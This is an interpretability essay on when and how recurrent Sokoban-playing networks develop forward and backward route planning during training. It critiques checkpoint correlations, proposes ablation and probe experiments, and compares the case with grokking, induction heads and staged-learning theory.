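The other two results are correlations across checkpoints. Checkpoints with more readable maps solved more additional levels when given thinking steps, and so did checkpoints whose maps improved more during those steps. Both correlations appear in all three layers.

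Bush and colleagues plot the layers and the two maps separately, but they don't report that any layer or either map developed first. The finished network seems to plan the box routes before the agent's path, but that is the order within a single level. A network could learn to plan both at the same stage of training and still plan the box routes first each time it plays.

### What the correlations can show

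Almost everything about a network improves early in training, so any two measures of its ability will probably correlate across checkpoints. The fifty checkpoints also aren't independent tests, because each differs only slightly from the one before.

A strong correlation is weak evidence about timing, as an invented example shows. Suppose the probe score climbs steadily for 10 million steps and then stays level. If the benefit from thinking takes 20 million steps to reach its full size, the correlation across the fifty checkpoints is 0.86. If the benefit instead starts growing only at 10 million steps, after the probe score has stopped rising, and grows until 20 million, the correlation is still about 0.7, even though the two increases don't overlap.

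Bush and colleagues describe something between these cases. They write that the network reliably benefits from thinking only once its final-layer maps are "sufficiently formed". This could mean that the network at first stored some marks on the board but couldn't yet extend them into routes, as we would expect if local heuristics came first.

A threshold like this can also appear without any separate stage. Suppose a level needs a route of 12 pushes, and the network marks each push correctly with the same probability, independently of the others:

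| Chance that each push is right | Chance that the whole route is right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |

When the marks are 70% accurate, the network almost never has a complete route, but when they are 90% accurate, it has one more than a quarter of the time. A steady improvement in one mechanism would therefore look like a late, sudden gain in levels solved.

The count of extra levels can overstate the benefit of thinking. According to an appendix, Bush and colleagues counted the levels that a checkpoint failed by default but solved with five thinking steps. They did not subtract the levels that it solved by default but failed after thinking. If thinking gained 30 levels and lost 30, the count would be 30, or 3% of the 1,000 levels, even though the network solved no more levels overall. An error of that size matters because the true benefit in a finished network is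 only about 5%. The error would also tend to grow early in training, since a network that can't yet solve any medium levels has no outcomes for thinking to change.

### Early labels describe early behaviour

The probes' labels come from each checkpoint's own play, which is very different early in training than at the end. The finished network's 3,000 training episodes contain 106,600 moves, or about 36 each. A checkpoint that failed every level would play until the time limit of 115 to 120 moves, often long after it had made the level unsolvable. Many of its labels would describe aimless walking.

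A low score early in training could mean that the network has no plan, or that its future moves are hard to predict from any plan. As the network improves, it stops wandering, and its scores could rise for that reason alone. Randomness could add to the effect. During training, the network samples its moves from the probabilities it computes, and only the finished network always takes the most likely move. If the checkpoints also sampled their moves, even a perfect probe could not have predicted all of them.

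A high early score is ambiguous too. Suppose a checkpoint pushes a box whenever the next square is a target and otherwise does nothing useful. If its cell state marks those pushes, a probe can decode them correctly, and the decoded "routes" will be one square long. A probe on the raw board would help, because it would also score well if nearby features of the board were enough to predict the pushes. Bush and colleagues report that comparison for the finished network but not for the checkpoints. The board probe would have to be 3×3, since a 1×1 probe's input doesn't include the squares next to a box.

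The researchers edited the maps in the finished network but not at the checkpoints. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes also give weight to channels that only happen to correlate with the plan. Without edits at the early checkpoints, we can't tell how much of an early probe score comes from such channels.

### A more specific measure

Bush and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism, acknowledging that a correlation between readable maps and the benefit from thinking doesn't link that benefit to the process that builds the maps. They respond with the second correlation, which uses how much the maps improve during the thinking steps. If the network builds plans bit by bit, extra time should improve its maps, and the number of additional levels it solves should be highest at the checkpoints where the maps improve most.

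The improvement is a better measure because a network could store a readable map that it computes all at once and never revises. Such a map would score well on the first measure but not on this one. The improvement is also measured within a single checkpoint on the same levels, so differences in behaviour between checkpoints distort it less.

The difference between tick 1 and tick 15 includes any improvement in the maps during the three ticks before a normal first move, which the network would get without extra time. Even a network that used only local heuristics might need all three ticks to apply them. Comparing tick 3 with tick 15 would remove this problem and would need no new measurements.

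The improvement during thinking also grows over training, so the invented example above applies to the second correlation too. Comparing several training runs would be more convincing. If the maps began to improve with thinking at 5 million steps in one run and at 15 million in another, and the extra levels appeared at the same point in each run, a general rise in ability would be a much less likely explanation.

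### Why thinking helps the finished network

The link between plans and thinking is much clearer in the fully trained network. Bush and colleagues tested this link on levels with the corridor trap, in which pushing the near box onto the near target blocks the way to the far one. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and found how many thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half the levels of each length.

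| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4 squares in one place, but none of the corridors has that length.)

Each extra thinking step lets the network handle corridors about four squares longer, as we would expect if a path has to grow along the corridor before the network can use it. In the decoded maps for the examples with 14-square corridors, the agent's planned path grows backward from the far box until it reaches the mouth of the corridor. The network then stops planning to push the near box onto the target and plans to push it out of the way.

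On 200 similar levels, the finished network solved none by default but the vast majority with thinking steps. Bush and colleagues also got this benefit without thinking steps by marking the corridor's entrance as a square the agent would step onto, as though the planned path already reached it. This let the network solve levels it would otherwise have failed, and it worked very well in the second layer. Marking the near box to be moved out of the way also worked, but in the second layer it did no better than random edits. They suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in that layer or just after it.

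So in the finished network, thinking time helps at least partly because it lengthens the path, and an edit can replace the time needed to grow it. The edit's result is much stronger evidence than a correlation, and the same experiment would work at a checkpoint. If the edit helped at the 5-million-step checkpoint but thinking time didn't, the network would already be able to use a path into the corridor but not yet able to grow one.

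### One score for two directions

None of the checkpoint measurements distinguishes forward from backward extension, because macro F1 counts a correct arrow the same at either end of a route. A network that only extends routes forward could improve as much during the thinking steps as one that only extends them backward, or one that does both at half the speed in each direction.

The existing probes could distinguish forward from backward planning if researchers scored the two ends of each route separately. For every box route of at least eight pushes, they could score the probe's predictions at each tick for the four squares nearest the box and the four nearest the target. If a checkpoint could extend routes only forward, the squares near the box would become correct first and those near the target last. If it could extend them only backward, the order would be reversed. A network that has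 learned to do both should fill in both ends first and the middle last.

In this test, the squares at one end of a route may simply be easier to predict, for example because many routes end with a push along a wall. Researchers would therefore need to compare how the scores change from tick to tick as well as how high they are. They would also have to leave out routes that the network never completed, which might exclude most routes at the earliest checkpoints.

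The corridor levels offer a second way to find when backward extension develops during training, since backward growth keeps the agent from failing in the decoded examples. At each checkpoint, researchers could find the longest corridor that the network can handle with plenty of thinking time. But this would measure how well the network extends the agent's path backward from a box, which may not develop together with extending a box's route backward from a target. An early checkpoint might also fail because it can't yet push the boxes properly, so the test would need control levels in which nothing can block the corridor.

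### When thinking began to help the second network

Taufeeque and colleagues followed the benefit from thinking through the whole 2-billion-step training run of their own DRC(3,3). They measured it as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the success rate with none, so levels lost through thinking count against it. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, and it grew slightly until 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. (A figure caption says that it increases on hard levels, without giving a date.)

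The decline on medium levels doesn't necessarily mean that the network planned less. Thinking can help only on levels the network would otherwise fail, and there are fewer of those as it improves. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network also got better at deciding for itself when to think.

There is some evidence that, by the end of training, the agent sometimes walks in loops to gain time to plan. It touches no boxes during these loops, which usually occur near the start of a level. When the researchers forced the agent to think for six steps before moving, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. On hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded box map rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other episodes. Part of this difference may arise because the maps were worse when loops began, with an F1 of 51% against 68%, and so had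 more room to improve.

If the network already takes time to think on its own, forcing it to think longer will add less. The measured benefit of forced thinking could then fall even as the network's planning improves. The benefit is therefore a reasonable sign that some form of planning has begun, but a poor measure of how much the network plans later in training.

### Two sets of dates

The table below lists these results alongside the point in training when the suppression pattern appeared, which Taufeeque and colleagues inferred from the signs of averaged weights. The last column gives the number of weight updates up to each point.

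| Network | Finding | Environment steps | Share of run | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Both maps readable, and thinking improves them and solves extra levels | "Early", within the first 50 million | First 20% | Up to 156,000 |
| Bush and colleagues | Maps improve slightly | 50 to 250 million | Last 80% | 156,000 to 781,000 |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Suppression pattern has its final signs | 19 million | 1% | 3,700 |
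| Taufeeque and colleagues | Most of the thinking benefit present | By 70 million | 3.5% | 13,700 |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Benefit grows slightly | 70 to 200 million | Up to 10% | 13,700 to 39,000 |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | Benefit holds on hard levels and declines on medium ones | After 200 million | Last 90% | 39,000 to 391,000 |

The two networks in the table were updated at different rates per step, so their results can't be read as one history in which the maps form, suppression appears at 19 million steps and the benefit from thinking is mostly complete by 70 million. Bush and colleagues trained on batches of 16 sequences, each 20 steps long, which is 320 steps per update if they counted batches in the usual way. The other network used 5,120 steps per update. On that assumption, Bush and colleagues' network received 16 times as many updates per step, and about twice as many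 in total, although its run was an eighth as long.

Suppression appeared at 19 million steps in the other network. We would expect it at 19 million steps in the network of Bush and colleagues if it depends on the number of steps, at 2.4 million if it depends on the share of the training run completed, and at 1.2 million, just after the first checkpoint, if it depends on the number of updates. None of these estimates is clearly right, because an update based on 16 times as many steps is usually more reliable, but not 16 times as useful.

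The games also differ. Bush and colleagues gave their network a symbolic board, so it didn't have to learn what the colours in an image stand for. Their game also had a smaller penalty per step, so the network may have learned to take more thinking time on its own, in which case forced thinking would help it less. The two groups also gave their networks different amounts of thinking time and counted the extra levels differently, so the same network could show the benefit at different points in training under the two methods.

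The dates at 19 and 70 million steps come from the same network but mark different kinds of event. At 19 million steps, the two averages for suppression acquired the right signs. By 70 million, most of the gradual increase in the benefit from thinking was over. That benefit may have begun before 19 million steps, in which case the network was using extra time before its suppression pattern was in place. To put the two in order, we would need to know when the benefit first rose clearly above zero and when the suppression became strong enough to decide between two routes.

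## Evidence from behaviour: do local heuristics come first?

The published results on how well these networks play are compatible with a network that learned local heuristics before it learned to plan, or with one that builds paths from early in training but can't yet build long ones. Nobody has published an experiment that would distinguish between these possibilities.

### Three rules that go by the same name

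Researchers use "heuristic" for at least three different rules, and each would affect an early checkpoint differently.

The *greedy push* rule is to move a box onto a nearby target whenever possible, regardless of the effect on the other boxes. A checkpoint that relied on this rule would place its first box early and do well on open boards. It would fall into the corridor trap however short the corridor, because the rule doesn't depend on what lies inside, and extra thinking time would make no difference.

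*Dead-end avoidance* rejects pushes into corners, or against walls with no target along them. It never proposes a push, so it can't solve a level alone. An early checkpoint with this rule would lose fewer levels to cornered boxes but would still block corridors with boxes on targets, which the rule treats as safe. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the finished network's plan in 2024, it similarly avoided pushing a box against a wall if the box would later have to leave that wall. That behaviour isn't purely local, because it depends on where the box is going. In a later paper, they mention "deadlock prevention heuristics" that use negative marks in the short-term path channels, which suggests that avoidance and planning share machinery by the end of training.

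A *drawn segment* is a short piece of route that the encoder kernels mark directly from the picture. A checkpoint that could draw segments but not extend them would do well when a box is close to a target and in line with it, but badly when the route is long or has several corners. It would play about as well without memory of earlier moves, because it could redraw the same segments every time.

### How well the networks play early in training

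The DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues solved 80% of unfiltered test levels after 20 million steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five networks of this design and found that their learning curves were compatible with the earlier ones, so the figure is probably a fair guide to their networks too. Their own table of solve rates starts at 100 million steps, and includes a ResNet with no memory between moves:

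| Environment steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

A network can solve 80% of unfiltered levels without extending paths. The one-layer network that Guez and colleagues ran with its memory wiped solved about 95% of them. It ran its layer only once per move, so the kernels that could carry marks from square to square received only zeros as input. It could only detect patterns in the picture and pass them to the fully connected layers that choose the move. An early DRC(3,3) could therefore have reached 80% with local rules.

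Some evidence suggests that the DRC didn't rely entirely on local rules early in training. A plain convolutional network can also detect a box next to a target, yet it solved only 25% of levels after 20 million steps, and the ResNet of Guez and colleagues solved 14%. If local rules accounted for nearly all of the DRC's early success, we might expect these networks to learn them at a similar speed. The gap suggests that the DRC's recurrent layers were already helping by then, but they may simply have made learning faster, whatever the network was learning. A DRC(9,1), which has nine separate layers instead of three repeated ones, also learned more slowly at first than the DRC(3,3), although it eventually performed about as well.

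The network with memory had an advantage on medium levels only later in training, if we compare the two networks at equal scores on the easier, unfiltered levels. The DRC(3,3) in the table solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels after 100 million steps, and the ResNet reached the same score after a billion. At those points, the DRC solved 47.9% of medium levels and the ResNet 50.0%. When both solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, the DRC solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%.

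This pattern might mean that both networks first learned similar local rules and that the DRC later learned to plan better. But the examples from Bush and colleagues suggest that a ResNet can also build routes from layer to layer, so equal scores could just as well mean that both networks were planning.

### Did success come before thinking helped?

A network that plays well before it can use extra thinking time may not be planning yet. The published timings don't establish that this happened. The network of Taufeeque and colleagues scored 80% at 20 million steps and had most of the benefit from thinking by 70 million, so the benefit was probably already growing when the network reached 80%.

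The two measurements also use different levels. The 80% is for unfiltered levels, while both groups measured the benefit from thinking on harder ones. After 20 million steps, a network might fail nearly every medium level however long it thinks, yet still benefit from thinking on the fifth of unfiltered levels it otherwise fails. A fair comparison would require measuring both on unfiltered levels at each checkpoint.

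A checkpoint that played well but gained nothing from thinking might still be planning. The DRC(1,9) that Bush and colleagues trained comes close to this. It played fairly well, but five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more medium levels, compared with 5.3% for their DRC(9,1). Yet its maps of the future improved over the 45 extra ticks, and editing its planned path changed its behaviour very reliably. The network had plans and could improve them, but the improvements rarely let it solve a level it would otherwise have failed.

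Other networks may gain nothing from extra thinking steps because they lack a plan that grows. Guez and colleagues found no improvement from extra steps in an ordinary LSTM, whose memory is a list of numbers not arranged like the board. A larger LSTM still solved 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps. So if an early checkpoint played well but didn't benefit from thinking, that would be a reason to suspect it used local rules, but confirming this would still require probes and edits.

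### Greedy mistakes in finished networks

Fully trained networks still make mistakes of the kind a greedy push would cause. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised their network's success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with those steps, the agent running without them put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than it does on average across all levels. Their DRC(1,1) also played less greedily when given thinking steps.

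These levels were included only if the network failed to solve them when it moved immediately. The four-step difference therefore shows how the network goes wrong when it lacks time, but not how often it makes this kind of mistake.

The clearest failures are on Bush and colleagues' 200 corridor levels, which they call *Cutoff* levels. The finished network solves none of them by default but solves most when given thinking steps. It does very well on ordinary unfiltered levels, so it scores zero here because the Cutoff levels expose one weakness particularly well.

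Such mistakes in a finished network don't show what it learned first. They could be remnants of a rule from early training, but another good explanation is that training rewards a capable planner for acting quickly.

If the network of Taufeeque and colleagues waited for six extra moves at the start of every unfiltered level, it would lose 0.6 points at 0.1 points per move. It would also receive the final 10 points later, and on a level with the median solution length, discounting would reduce their value from about 4 points to 3.3. The possible gain is much smaller, since the finished network fails only 0.7% of these levels. Solving one instead of failing it is worth at most about 23 points: 14 for the boxes and the level, and 9 for finishing 90 steps sooner. Even if waiting let the network solve every level it now fails, the average gain would be only about 0.16 points per level.

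Waiting only on difficult levels would be better still, and the network seems to do this to some extent by walking in loops. But it has to recognise those levels first, so a planner trained mostly on easy levels would sometimes move too soon, even if it had never learned a greedy rule.

### A path-builder with a short reach

The young network's success on easy levels and its greedy mistakes on harder ones could both come from the same path-building mechanism. On this account, the network already extends paths from boxes and targets, but they fade after a few squares. Short paths are enough for many easy levels. In a corridor trap, the path back from the far box doesn't reach the entrance before the agent has to move, so nothing in the plan prevents the agent from pushing the near box onto its target. As training strengthens the kernels, the paths get longer and the network solves harder levels.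 Planning would then seem to have replaced a heuristic, even though only the length of the paths had changed.

The trained network of Bush and colleagues behaves much more like this than like a network with a fixed greedy rule. A greedy push would block a corridor of any length, but this network often solves the shortest corridors without extra thinking time and needs it only for longer ones.

The greedy push also appears in the decoded plan until the path from the far box reaches the entrance. Adding the missing mark at the entrance was often enough to prevent this mistake. If a separate reflex were responsible, we might expect the agent to make the push even against its plan.

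This is fairly good evidence that short reach explains the finished network's greedy mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about early training, because a separate rule could have existed for a few million steps and then disappeared.

A heuristic could also have become part of the planner. The most plausible candidate is drawing segments, which the network could have learned first and kept when it learned to extend them. The disagreement is then about whether the network could ever draw segments but not extend them. Solve rates can't settle this, because a network that extends its segments by only one or two squares would play almost the same way as one that can't extend them at all.

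### How to tell the explanations apart

One useful experiment would be to wipe the network's whole hidden state before every move at early checkpoints, which wouldn't require knowing which channels hold the plan. In the finished network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that wiping the path channels' memory more than halved the number of medium levels solved. The early test should use unfiltered levels that the checkpoint normally solves, because it may solve too few medium levels for a drop to be visible.

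A large fall would mean that the network already depended on something it had worked out on earlier moves, as a long plan requires. A small fall would be harder to interpret, because neither local rules nor short paths need memory. The network can rebuild a short path in the nine layers of computation before each move.

A second experiment could separate these cases by leaving the memory alone and removing the weights that extend marks to neighbouring squares. The two experiments together should give these results:

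| What the checkpoint relies on | Wipe memory before each move | Remove extension weights |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules, including drawn segments | Small fall | Small fall |
| Short paths rebuilt at each move | Small fall | Large fall |
| Long paths carried between moves | Large fall | Large fall |

The second experiment is harder because of the shifts between channels. Zeroing all of a kernel's outer weights could also cut connections that merely copy a mark. Researchers would therefore have to identify the extension weights at each checkpoint and compare the damage from removing them with the damage from removing other weights of similar size.

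It would also help to group the levels by the length of their shortest solutions, which Taufeeque and colleagues have released. If paths gradually get longer during training, removing the extension weights should first affect levels with long routes and barely affect those with the shortest routes. If the network relies on local rules until extension appears, removing those weights before then should have little effect at any solution length.

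A third approach would be to find out when the agent starts choosing to wait during training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions of the DRC(3,3) for 800 million steps with an extra action that leaves the agent where it is. The penalty was 0.1 points for moving and between 0.05 and 0.1 for waiting. The agent waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total number of steps it spent waiting or walking in loops stayed roughly constant. Waiting had therefore replaced some of the loops, which supports the idea that the agent walks in loops to gain time.

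An agent that relies only on local rules has no reason to take extra time. Checkpoints from a run like this could therefore show when waiting becomes useful, without researchers forcing the agent to think. An untrained agent also waits at random, so researchers would need to look for waiting concentrated at the start of levels, where most of the finished network's loops begin. This method would probably date planning too late, since the network has to be able to improve its plans before it can learn that the improvement is worth the delay.

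## Arguments and comparable cases: can such a planner be built up in useful steps?

Training makes many thousands of small changes to the weights, favouring whatever helps at the time, so it can't install a complete planner at once. It can add the parts gradually if each one helps a little when it first appears, but would be unlikely to find them if they were useless until all of them were in place. This argument for gradual assembly has five premises, and the evidence from Sokoban networks supports some of them better than others.

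| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Training favours changes that raise reward now | Follows from the training method |
| A marked push beside a target helps by itself | Inference from the reward scheme |
| Each added square of reach solves more levels | Finished networks on specially built levels; inference for early training |
| Either direction of extension helps without the other | Inference, and doubtful for forward extension |
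| Suppression helps once routes conflict | One handmade level in a finished network; inference for early training |

All five networks that Taufeeque and colleagues examined ended up with kernels for planning both forward and backward, which also gives some support to the conclusion as a whole. If the planner depended on an unlikely large change, some of those runs would probably have failed to develop it. A path of small useful steps therefore very likely exists, but we can't tell from this which steps came first.

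### What each part would add

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that would improve results if the other weights stayed the same, regardless of what the weight might be useful for later. Those results include the network's estimate of future reward as well as its choice of moves, and the same recurrent layers feed both. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the finished network makes this estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, a route mark might have helped to predict reward before it had any influence on the agent's moves.

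A mark on the push beside a target is useful only if something turns it into a move. The trained network does this through several other channels, which may not have had that role early in training. However, the small network at the end receives every square of the top layer, so it could learn to respond to the mark directly. This connection is easy to learn because the push earns a point immediately.

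The points for individual boxes also support the third premise. Suppose a network gets each of the four boxes onto a target with the same probability, independently of the others. Ignoring discounting and the penalty for each step, raising that probability from 20% to 30% adds 0.4 points for boxes but less than 0.07 for solved levels, because the network still almost never places all four. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds the same 0.4 points for boxes and about 2.5 for solved levels. A longer reach therefore increases the reward well before the network solves many levels. If the only reward were the 10 points for a finished level, the early improvements would add almost no reward.

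In the fully trained network, a difference of one square in how far a route extends can change the plan. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues drew two competing routes in advance. The longer route won when both stopped two squares short of the target, but lost when it stopped three squares short. This fits the premise, but the evidence comes from one handmade level and a network that could already plan.

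The premise also depends on the network's design. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between its internal representations of a graph's connections. Another transformer, trained on small trees, works towards the answer step by step from layer to layer. A network like the first has no partial route that training could lengthen. A DRC's kernels reach only neighbouring squares, so it has far fewer alternatives to building long routes piece by piece.

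The fourth premise is the weakest. In a corridor, either kind of extension can fill in a route alone, although it takes about twice as long as both together. But the network also has to choose a route, which means selecting a push at the square where the box stands. Backward extension carries activity from the target to that square, so it can indicate which first push leads to the target. Forward extension carries activity away from the box, so even a route that reaches a target changes nothing at the box's square unless some signal comes back.

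Forward extension probably has some value alone, but less than backward extension. Pooling spreads a weak signal across the whole board, and the small final network could learn to detect that a forward route has reached a target. It would have to learn this separately for different positions, because its weights are not shared between squares as a kernel's are. Forward extension could also help the agent continue a push it has already begun.

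Suppression becomes more useful as marks get stronger. With a suppression weight of −0.2, a mark of 0.6 lowers a competing mark by 0.12, while a mark of 0.05 lowers it by only 0.01. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to develop suppression before there are marks to suppress. Two marks on a single square are enough, even if neither belongs to a long route. The suppression weights settled into their final signs between 10 and 19 million steps, which suggests that the network had direction marks by then, though those marks may not have extended across the board.

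### Could half a planner do harm?

One objection is that extending a plan with nothing to stop it would draw routes through walls and past targets. Taufeeque and colleagues saw something like this when they multiplied the kernels that read the hidden state by 1.4. The plan got stuck in a loop, and activity outside the loop changed rapidly and apparently at random from step to step.

But new extension kernels would be weak at first. If each one passes on 30% of a mark's strength, only 9% is left after two squares and under 3% after three. A route that fades this quickly can't run far past its target, so the network doesn't need a stopping mechanism at first. The mechanism only has to strengthen along with the kernels. It may also be able to develop without a planner, since the encoder can put negative marks beside walls directly from the picture. These marks might be useful alone by discouraging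 pushes that would trap a box.

Another objection is that forward and backward extension may be too closely connected to develop separately. They use weights at different positions, but often in kernels that link the same channels. Neither weight helps much until those channels represent a direction of movement and a later part of the network responds to them. If those two things are what take longest to learn, both weights become useful at the same time, and training may strengthen them together.

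### Which end comes first?

The rewards favor learning that starts at the targets. Imagine an untrained agent that picks each of its four moves with equal probability and is standing behind a box, in line with a target. If the box needs one push, the agent has a 25% chance of making it on its next move, but if the box needs three, the chance of making them all in a row is less than 2%. Most of the agent's early rewards will therefore come from boxes already close to targets.

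Once the agent has learned the last push onto a target, it needs only one lucky move, instead of two, to get a box there from two squares away. Learning that push makes the one before it easier to learn, and so on, away from the target. The encoder covers about four squares in each direction, so the encoder alone may handle the first few pushes learned. At greater distances, the network needs backward extension to bring the target's influence to the box.

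There is also a case for forward extension. An untrained agent pushes boxes far more often than it gets them onto targets, so it has more experience of how routes begin than of how they end. After pushing a box right, it is already in position to push right again, so a kernel that marks the next square in the same direction would encode a sensible guess about the box's next move, even with no target nearby.

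Whichever direction develops first could reduce the need for the other. If backward extension reaches six squares and forward extension reaches two, together they can close a gap of eight. On a small board where most gaps are shorter than six, forward extension adds little reach, but it would still help clear dead ends and finish routes sooner. Bush and colleagues note that one of the best Sokoban programs that don't use deep learning also plans forward and backward.

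The three orders predict different things at early checkpoints:

| Order | Mark on a box's square when a distant target moves | Routes that fail to clear | Benefit from thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward first | Changes | Those that grew from targets | Grows with backward reach |
| Forward first | Stays the same | Those that grew from boxes | Small until backward extension appears |
| Together | Starts to change when both kinds appear | Neither kind in particular | Rises quickly, because routes grow at both ends |

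"Distant" here means too far for the encoder to link the target to the box directly. Researchers should check the mark as well as the agent's move, because the final network receives the whole board and might respond to the target without any route.

On these arguments, forward-first looks the least likely of the three. Choosing between the other two is harder. Even if backward extension did come first, the reason could be either that rewards arrive at targets or that targets have to influence the choice made at the box. Researchers could test this by training a network that receives its points for boxes only at the end of the episode. Backward extension should lose much of its lead if the timing of the rewards explains the order, but keep it if the direction of influence does.

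### Gradual change behind sudden gains

A sudden improvement in behaviour can be a poor guide to when a mechanism formed. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the possible sums in a task that involved adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. The model soon memorised those sums but failed on the rest until much later, when its accuracy on them rose sharply.

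Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network did the addition, which involved representing the numbers as waves of a few frequencies. They then measured how much the network relied on those frequencies at each checkpoint saved during training. This mechanism grew steadily from about 1,400 to 9,400 passes through the training data. Most of the jump in accuracy came after that, while the network was losing its memorised answers.

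The method applies well to Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues traced suppression in essentially the same way. The explanation for the jump is less applicable because it depended on a small, fixed set of examples that the network could memorise and on a penalty for large weights that discouraged memorising. A Sokoban network trains on 900,000 levels, and its experience keeps changing as its play changes. There is also no published jump in its solve rate.

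A network can build up a solution gradually even when partial solutions don't improve its performance. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2022 result on sparse parity, where a network must tell whether the number of ones among a few relevant bits is odd or even. A network that uses all but one of those bits does no better than guessing. Yet the network changed gradually, in a way its error rate didn't reflect, before its performance suddenly improved. A planner is much easier to build up gradually in Sokoban, because a partly correct plan can still earn points.

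Induction heads are a closer match for a mechanism made of several parts. They are components of a language model that continue repeated text. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dalloway" earlier, they make "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". They usually depend on a component in an earlier layer that attaches to each word information about the word before it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the heads form abruptly, at about the same time as the model becomes much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the model's design to build in information about the previous word, this improvement came earlier.

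In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Aaditya Singh and colleagues traced the abrupt change to interacting parts of the mechanism. The timing of the change therefore doesn't show when each part began to form.

The experiment with the changed design would be worth copying. Researchers could train a DRC with working backward extension built into a few fixed channels, and see whether forward extension then appears sooner, later or not at all. We can infer little about Sokoban from the timing of induction heads, because language models learn from text that stays the same whatever they do, and they can connect distant words in one step.

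Language models also offer a parallel for local heuristics. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training, cites evidence that they learn early to predict each word from the previous word alone. This could be because networks learn simple patterns more readily, or only because such patterns are common in the data. Pushing a nearby box straight onto a target is both simple and common, so finding that a Sokoban network learned it first wouldn't show which explanation is right.

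### When should learning happen in stages?

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why many networks learn in stages, with long plateaus between bursts of improvement. In this account, a convolutional network can behave for a while as if it had only one kernel, then as if it had two, and so on.

Their simplest case shows why. Let u be a weight leading into a unit and v a weight leading out of it. While both are small, they grow according to

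du/dt = s · v and dv/dt = s · u,

where s measures how useful the unit's pattern is for the task. Each weight depends on the other, just as a route mark is useless until something responds to it. Growth is therefore slow at first and then exponential, at a rate set by s. If all weights start at about size ε, then by the time the most useful pattern reaches a size of about 1, a pattern with usefulness s₂ instead of s₁ has reached roughly ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

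| Usefulness of the weaker pattern | Its size if weights start at 0.001 | Its size if weights start at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the stronger | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The weights of Taufeeque and colleagues' main network start with a standard deviation of at most about 0.06. If the formula applied to this network, backward and forward extension would develop in clearly separate stages only if backward extension were far more useful. With a modest advantage, backward extension would start growing earlier, but the two would overlap for most of their growth.

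Zhang and colleagues also analyse a case where a unit's output depends on products of its weights. There, the order comes from random differences at the start of training. A DRC's gates multiply one another, so chance might affect the order there too. But both of Zhang and colleagues' cases concern small networks learning from correct answers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes establishing such dynamics for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

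The training procedure also matters. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) studied Muon, a recent method for updating weights. Muon learned several features in parallel when each update used all the data, but the noise from small batches made it learn them one after another. Applying this to the Sokoban networks is a stretch, but if noise had the same effect on them, we would expect more distinct stages in Bush and colleagues' network, which apparently used much smaller batches.

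### Stages in an agent trained by reward

In the closest comparable case, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an empty 11×11 room. The reward shrank the longer the mouse took. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere.

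In many runs, the agent went through three stages. It first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner but went through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. The middle stage looks a lot like a local heuristic, since the agent could behave this way by turning towards cheese that was directly above it or directly to its left.

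Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between reward and complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more settings of the weights near the current ones work about equally well. Over 25 runs, it averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. For an idealised learner, a more complex policy takes over after n* episodes, where

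n* / log n* = (increase in complexity) / (increase in average reward).

Going from 28 to 126 would take about 19,300 episodes if it added 0.05 points of reward, and about 8,900 if it added 0.1. These rewards are invented, and the link between this learner and ordinary training is unproven. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in networks that learn from correct answers, which move from simple shortcuts to complex features once they have enough data to justify the change. By this reasoning, if forward and backward extension are about equally complex, whichever adds more reward should come first.

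The mouse experiments also show that a useful intermediate step may not appear as a visible stage in training. Elliott and colleagues varied how often the cheese was in the corner and how strongly they discounted later rewards, with 14 or 15 runs per setting. In two of the twelve settings, every run skipped the middle stage, and in another, some runs did. A Sokoban network could likewise skip a stage of local heuristics, or go through it under one reward scheme but not another. This is another reason not to assume that the networks studied by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues developed in the same order.

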